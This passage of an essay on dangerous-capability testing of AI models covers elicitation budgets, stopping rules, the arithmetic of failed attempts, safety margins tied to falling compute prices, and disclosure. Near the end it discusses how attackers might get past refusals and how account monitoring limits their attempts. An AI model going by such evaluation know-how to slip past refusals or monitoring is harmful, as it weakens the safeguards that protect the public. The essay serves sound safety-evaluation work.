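The criminal group can't fine-tune a closed model if the developer doesn't offer that service, so it can't gain the last 19 points. Only someone who stole the weights could. Limiting the model to vetted organisations would do little to stop such a thief, who doesn't need a customer account, but better protection for the weights would help. Testing to the ceiling correctly identified a danger in this case, but the policy attached to the score restricts customers when the danger comes from thieves.

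The group can't gain the scaffold's 9 points on its own, because it can't build that scaffold in a week. But someone else could publish one that is just as good, which would raise the group's score to 53. The developer could release the model without extra safeguards now and watch for better scaffolds, or it could add refusals and monitoring from the start. If these safeguards take little work to add, adding them now avoids the weeks when attackers have the new scaffold and the developer is still responding.

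One argument for measuring as high as possible, and then reading the result for each attacker, is that a developer's estimate of what attackers can do is partly guesswork and may change. If the developer has run only the matched test, it has to test again after each change. Recording the score at each level of effort lets it look up the result for the new attacker instead, and see how close the model is to a threshold that nobody can reach yet. AISI describes a similar approach, in which it tests models at the upper limit of their abilities and also uses elicitation experiments to relate those abilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different malicious actors.

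Getting the extra information takes money and time, and in this example the ceiling test took three months longer than the others. The 19 points are also only what fine-tuning added on top of the better scaffold and the extra computation. With the public scaffold, fine-tuning might have added 5 points or 30. Testing every combination of three improvements means testing 2³ = 8 versions, and ten improvements would mean 1,024. The developer can skip most of these by testing only the combinations that a real attacker might have.

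This method works best for things testers can remove, such as a scaffold, a fine-tuned version or part of a token budget. They can't remove an expert's knowledge of virology to see how the same person would do as a novice. They also can't infer a novice's result from the model's own score, because novices using models did much worse than the models alone on some of Zhang and colleagues' written tests and better on another. A developer that wants to know what novices could do in biology therefore still has to test novices.

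## When enough has been tried: stopping rules, safety margins and disclosure

Whichever standard testers follow, the model has usually failed some of the tasks by the time they stop. The developer then has to decide whether a real attacker would have failed too. The answer depends partly on whether more work would have raised the score, and partly on how many attempts the testers made.

### When the score stops rising

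One sign that testers have done enough is that extra spending no longer raises the score. If performance was still rising when the test ended, AISI treats the score as only a lower limit on the model's ability. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computation stops enabling the model to complete harder tasks. METR (2026) calls this point the "practical plateau" and notes that it isn't well defined if the score keeps rising.

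Testers can sometimes stop before performance plateaus. If an attacker has $1,000, testers who have measured performance at every budget up to $1,000 have covered that attacker's spending, even if the model would do better at $10,000. They need to reach a plateau when the attacker can outspend them, or when the result has to hold after computation gets cheaper.

A curve can also look flat when it isn't. On 100 tasks with a success rate of about 40%, chance typically moves the score by about 5 points, which could hide a real gain of the same size. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, reduces this problem by giving models the same tasks at budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 and measuring the gain on each task. At budgets above $1, the models typically left some of the money unspent. Raising the cap can't help a model that has already submitted its answer, but telling it to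 keep checking its work might.

A plateau also applies only to the method that produced it. METR cites a 2024 study in which Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts up to ten-thousandfold and found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing. When correct answers could not be recognised automatically, common methods of choosing one, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. An attacker with a better way of checking answers could therefore keep improving after the testers' results had levelled off.

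### Practice tasks and avoidable failures

Testers improve prompts and scaffolds by hand, so they also need a rule for when to stop. In its 2024 guidelines, METR proposed dividing the tasks into a practice set and a final set. Testers study the model's failures on the practice set and fix what they can. They stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures, such as instructions cut off by a bug, and dealt with every major type of real failure. If new types of failure keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important causes. Then they run the final set.

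Keeping the practice tasks separate from the final tasks shows whether the improvements work on tasks the testers haven't studied. If the practice score is much higher than the final score, the testers may have fitted their prompts too closely to the practice tasks. In that case, METR suggests also running a less tailored agent, because the tailoring could be lowering the final score.

Some fixes help on one kind of task and hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. METR calls these tradeoffs and gives testers two options. They can patch them during the final test, or they can work on them in the practice set and count any that remain as real failures. Patching seems better when the test represents an attacker with a single target, who can adjust the agent to that target without caring how it performs elsewhere.

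After the final test, the testers should read every run in which the model failed and write down why. An outside reviewer can then check whether the failures were avoidable. Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 tasks and the model solves 37. If the reviewer finds that 15 of the 63 failures were avoidable, the score could be as high as 52, so the test hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold.

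The pattern of scores can also reveal a badly run test. METR regards a low success rate on easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation. If the total score falls significantly after testers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, because testers should do this only to remove obstacles.

METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. Two teams reaching the same score is better evidence than one team's score, especially if neither saw the other's work. The teams can also compare the techniques they found to estimate how many they both missed, as ecologists do when they count fish. Ecologists mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team finds 10 useful techniques, the other finds 8, and 6 are the same, the estimated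 total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. Together the teams found 12, so they have probably missed only one or two. If they had only 2 techniques in common, the estimate would be 40, of which they would have found 16. The estimate is too low if both teams took their ideas from the same papers, because their techniques would then overlap even if they had missed many others.

### What a run of failures proves

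Suppose testers make n attempts at a task and every one fails. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. An attacker who makes k attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p_max)^k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

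If the attacker gets as many attempts as the testers made, then k = n and the upper limit is 95%. A hundred failures therefore provide very little reassurance about an attacker who can also try a hundred times. To bring the limit down to 5%, the testers need

n/k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58

or about 58 failed attempts for each attempt the attacker has.

| Failed test attempts for each attempt the attacker has | Upper limit on the attacker's chance of at least one success |
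|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 58 | 5% |
| 298 | 1% |

These limits are deliberately pessimistic. Testers could instead treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then adjust for the failures. After n failures, the attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts is k / (n + k + 1). This is about 50% when both sides make 100 attempts, and it falls to 5% when the testers have about 19 failures for each of the attacker's attempts. Testers with good reason to think the task is very hard would need fewer failures, but their conclusion would depend partly on that belief.

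Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that every attempt, whether by a tester or an attacker, has the same chance of success. An attacker who has a better scaffold or learns from each failure has a higher chance, and testers cannot correct for that difference by running more attempts with their weaker setup.

Testers also can't pool failures from different tasks to draw a conclusion about one of them. In the earlier example, testers with $10,000 could make 1,000 attempts spread over 80 tasks. If they all failed, the upper limit on the average success rate would be 0.3%. But each task would have had only about 12 attempts, so the upper limit for any one task would be 22%. An attacker with 100 attempts at one of these tasks might be almost certain to succeed.

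Failures often cost more than successes, as they did in one of Irregular's tests. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra used an average of $664 of computation on each task it failed and $101 on each task it solved. If a failed hacking attempt also cost $664, testing for an attacker who has only 10 attempts would take about 580 failures and cost about $385,000.

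Testers can learn more from the same budget by testing each stage of an attack separately. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the model gets through each stage it reaches 10% of the time. The whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, so 300 full attempts would probably all fail. If the testers instead make 100 attempts at each stage, they will see about 10 successes per stage and can multiply the three rates. They would then estimate that an attacker making 100 full attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. This works only if they start the model from a realistic position at each stage, and if its chances there don't depend on how it got through the earlier ones. If the model never gets through one of the stages, they can judge that stage only by how many times the model failed.

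### How much room to leave for later

A safety margin is the gap testers leave between a measured result and a threshold to allow for what the test missed or what will improve later. METR wants testers to declare that their margin is sufficient and, ideally, to check later whether the model was more capable than they projected.

Falling prices suggest one way to set the margin. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from MIT, estimated that the price of a given performance on several benchmarks fell 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. If an attacker has a budget B and the price falls by a factor of f each year, a test meant to hold for t years should spend

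B × f^t

For the criminal group with $60,000 to spend on computation, testers should spend $300,000 to $600,000 if the result is meant to stay valid for a year, or about $134,000 to $190,000 for six months.

Testers could apply the safety margin to the score instead of the budget. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 points, a budget 5 to 10 times as large adds about 12 to 17 points. With a threshold of 50, the model would have to score no more than 33 to 38 at the attacker's present budget. This costs much less than running the larger test, but it assumes that each doubling will keep adding 5 points. AISI is developing methods to forecast performance at high budgets from cheaper runs.

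Researchers disagree about how fast prices are falling. Even within Gundlach and colleagues' study, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores on a science benchmark and only 1.7 for the lowest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also gives a rough figure of 5 to 10 times a year in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. In its example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on an advanced mathematics benchmark in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall at 13 times a year.

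In *The Price of Intelligence*, an Oxford study, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall. The price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and did not fall during the last six months. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, which matters more to an attacker. But the per-task figures covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu says they can't be used to test Epoch AI's estimate. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues focus on those with the best performance for their price. An attacker can choose the best-value models, so the estimates of a faster fall may be closer to what attackers experience.

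Most of the fall in price comes from new models, though. Zhu found that the listed price of a given model dropped by only about 7% a year, so a developer of a closed model shouldn't assume that $60,000 will buy 5 to 10 times as many attempts with the same model next year. The 5-to-10-fold figure is better for estimating what attackers will be able to do with whatever models are on sale by then. The cost of running an open-weight model may fall faster than a listed price, because anyone can move it to cheaper chips or more efficient software.

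Better scaffolds can also make an old model more dangerous, even if the price of computation stays the same. In the example of the three testing standards, a better scaffold added 9 points. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 points, making the budget about 3.5 times as large would add the same amount. A developer might therefore want a large margin even for a model whose price hardly changes, but it should say which improvements the margin is meant to cover.

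### Testing again

A developer that tests a model repeatedly can use a smaller safety margin. If it tests every three months and needs another month to finish each test and add safeguards, each result has to hold for four months. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the test needs to spend about 1.7 to 2.2 times the attacker's present budget. The developer can also test published scaffolds instead of guessing how much scaffolds will improve. But it has to pay for three more tests a year and keep enough staff to run them after launch.

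A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so re-testing can't replace a safety margin. The Frontier Model Forum says the reversibility of a release should affect when developers test. The margin has to last for as long as attackers would want to use the model. If that is two years, the same rate of price decline gives a factor of 25 to 100, so a test representing the criminal group would have to cost $1.5 million to $6 million. Attackers may switch to a better model sooner, but the developer can't know when one will appear. Later tests can still help the developer warn defenders and decide whether to publish the next model's weights.

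Re-testing a closed model also becomes less useful once attackers can download an equally capable one. Zhang, who devised the attacker taxonomy, cites a 2025 estimate from Epoch AI that open-weight models were six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. If a developer learns a year after release that its closed model is more dangerous than expected, it can restrict the model, but some attackers will have an alternative.

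### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a developer's stopping rule or margin only if the developer describes it. In December 2025, the group SaferAI rated the written safety policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The table shows the ratings for elicitation and later improvement.

| What SaferAI looked for in the policy | Highest ratings | Other companies |
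|---|---|---|
| Elicitation thorough enough to match realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five at 0% |
| A schedule for repeating tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or less |
| An allowance for later fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar improvements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Tracking of outside changes, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten at 10% or less |
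| Outside teams repeating the tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | None higher |
| Outside evaluators free to publish their findings | None | All at 0% |

Naver promised in its policy to run a new test every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised one at least every six months. SaferAI rated what companies had written down, so its scores don't show whether a company did the work. The ratings are also out of date for at least one company, Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy.

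In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of reports on 2025 models, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described any of their elicitation methods. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". The three companies' descriptions also had gaps. OpenAI said it had used scaffolds, customised prompts and versions of GPT-5 that rarely refuse, but did not say which tests it had used them in. Google DeepMind gave more detail about its tests of machine-learning research, which consisted of 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

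Some reports on 2026 models give a token budget or time limit, as Anthropic's did for its RNA design test and its planning exercise. But readers can't tell from these figures whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, or how many of the failures were avoidable.

Academic papers often leave out even basic test settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical subjects such as medicine and law. Of the papers they had in full, only 18.4% stated when the test took place. Many newer models have a setting that makes them reason at length before answering, which can greatly change the score. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models stated whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such settings.

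A useful report on a dangerous-capability test would describe the assumed attacker, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts at each task, how long the testers spent on improvements, and how the score changed with spending. If testers reported only that a model "failed all hacking tasks", readers couldn't tell whether the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success in 10 attempts was 5% or 95%. If they reported 580 failures on each task, readers could calculate that limit. Some details could help attackers, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain a dangerous procedure, but the number of attempts rarely would.

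### Naming the attacker before the results

A developer that sees the results before choosing which attacker to guard against can pick one that justifies the decision it wants to make. In the earlier example, the same model scored 44, 57 or 76, depending on how hard the testers tried. A developer with all three scores could claim it had only been worried about the five-person criminal group, and release the model without extra safeguards.

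Zhang proposes that developers write profiles of their attackers in advance, using all six attributes of his taxonomy. Each developer would include the profiles in its safety policy and explain in its report on each model how the tests reflected them. An independent body would check the profiles whenever the policy changed and the tests whenever the developer released a leading model. It would also keep a public register with the date of each profile, leaving out details that could help attackers. Economists and medical researchers already register their plans for trials, because researchers who choose their analysis afterwards tend to report distorted results.

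A developer could also register its stopping rule and the result that would change its decision. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos 5.2, Zvi wouldn't have had to ask what feasibility score would have changed the company's conclusion.

Registration wouldn't stop a developer from choosing to simulate a weak attacker, though outsiders could object before the test instead of after the release. Testers should still follow up on surprises. If the model shows an unexpected ability to find weaknesses in industrial equipment, they should test it further and disclose that they added the test later.

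### When testers can't rule danger out

David Krueger holds that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The arithmetic of failed attempts supports part of this view. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but no number of failures brings the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success down to zero. According to Zhang, Krueger also expects that no amount of investment will solve this problem in the foreseeable future. But after about 580 comparable failures at a task, a developer can still say that an attacker with 10 attempts and the same setup probably has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at that task. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much harm a success would cause.

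More attempts don't help if the model already passes the tests. A developer whose model correctly answers every written question about a pathogen would need a harder test, such as a laboratory trial. But even Hong and colleagues' trial couldn't rule out a doubling of success on a typical task.

After testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out that a model had reached the next weapons threshold. It has since reworded that threshold. A company may have good reasons to clarify a threshold, but a rewording that makes danger easier to rule out does not make the model less capable.

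A developer that can't rule out danger can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. It can also limit access to vetted customers to reduce the number of potential attackers. Either way, its case for release depends on safeguards, which it also has to test. A hundred failed attempts to get past a model's refusals are only weak evidence that an attacker who can make a hundred attempts will fail too. In SaferAI's ratings, no company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as that fewer than 1% of attempts get past them.

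The developer of a closed model can limit how many attempts an attacker gets by monitoring use and closing accounts. If it closes an account after 5 suspicious requests, its testers need about 290 failed attempts with no successes to bring the upper limit on that account's chance of success down to 5%, compared with 5,800 for an attacker who can make 100 requests. An attacker who opens 20 accounts can still make 100 requests, so this works only if the developer can also recognise a returning attacker.

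Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can make as many attempts as they can pay for, without anyone watching. If the developer of an open-weight model can't rule out danger, it can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own service while it does more tests, as Z.AI did before it published GLM-5.3. Governments have recognised restrictions on publishing weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang notes there is still no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.
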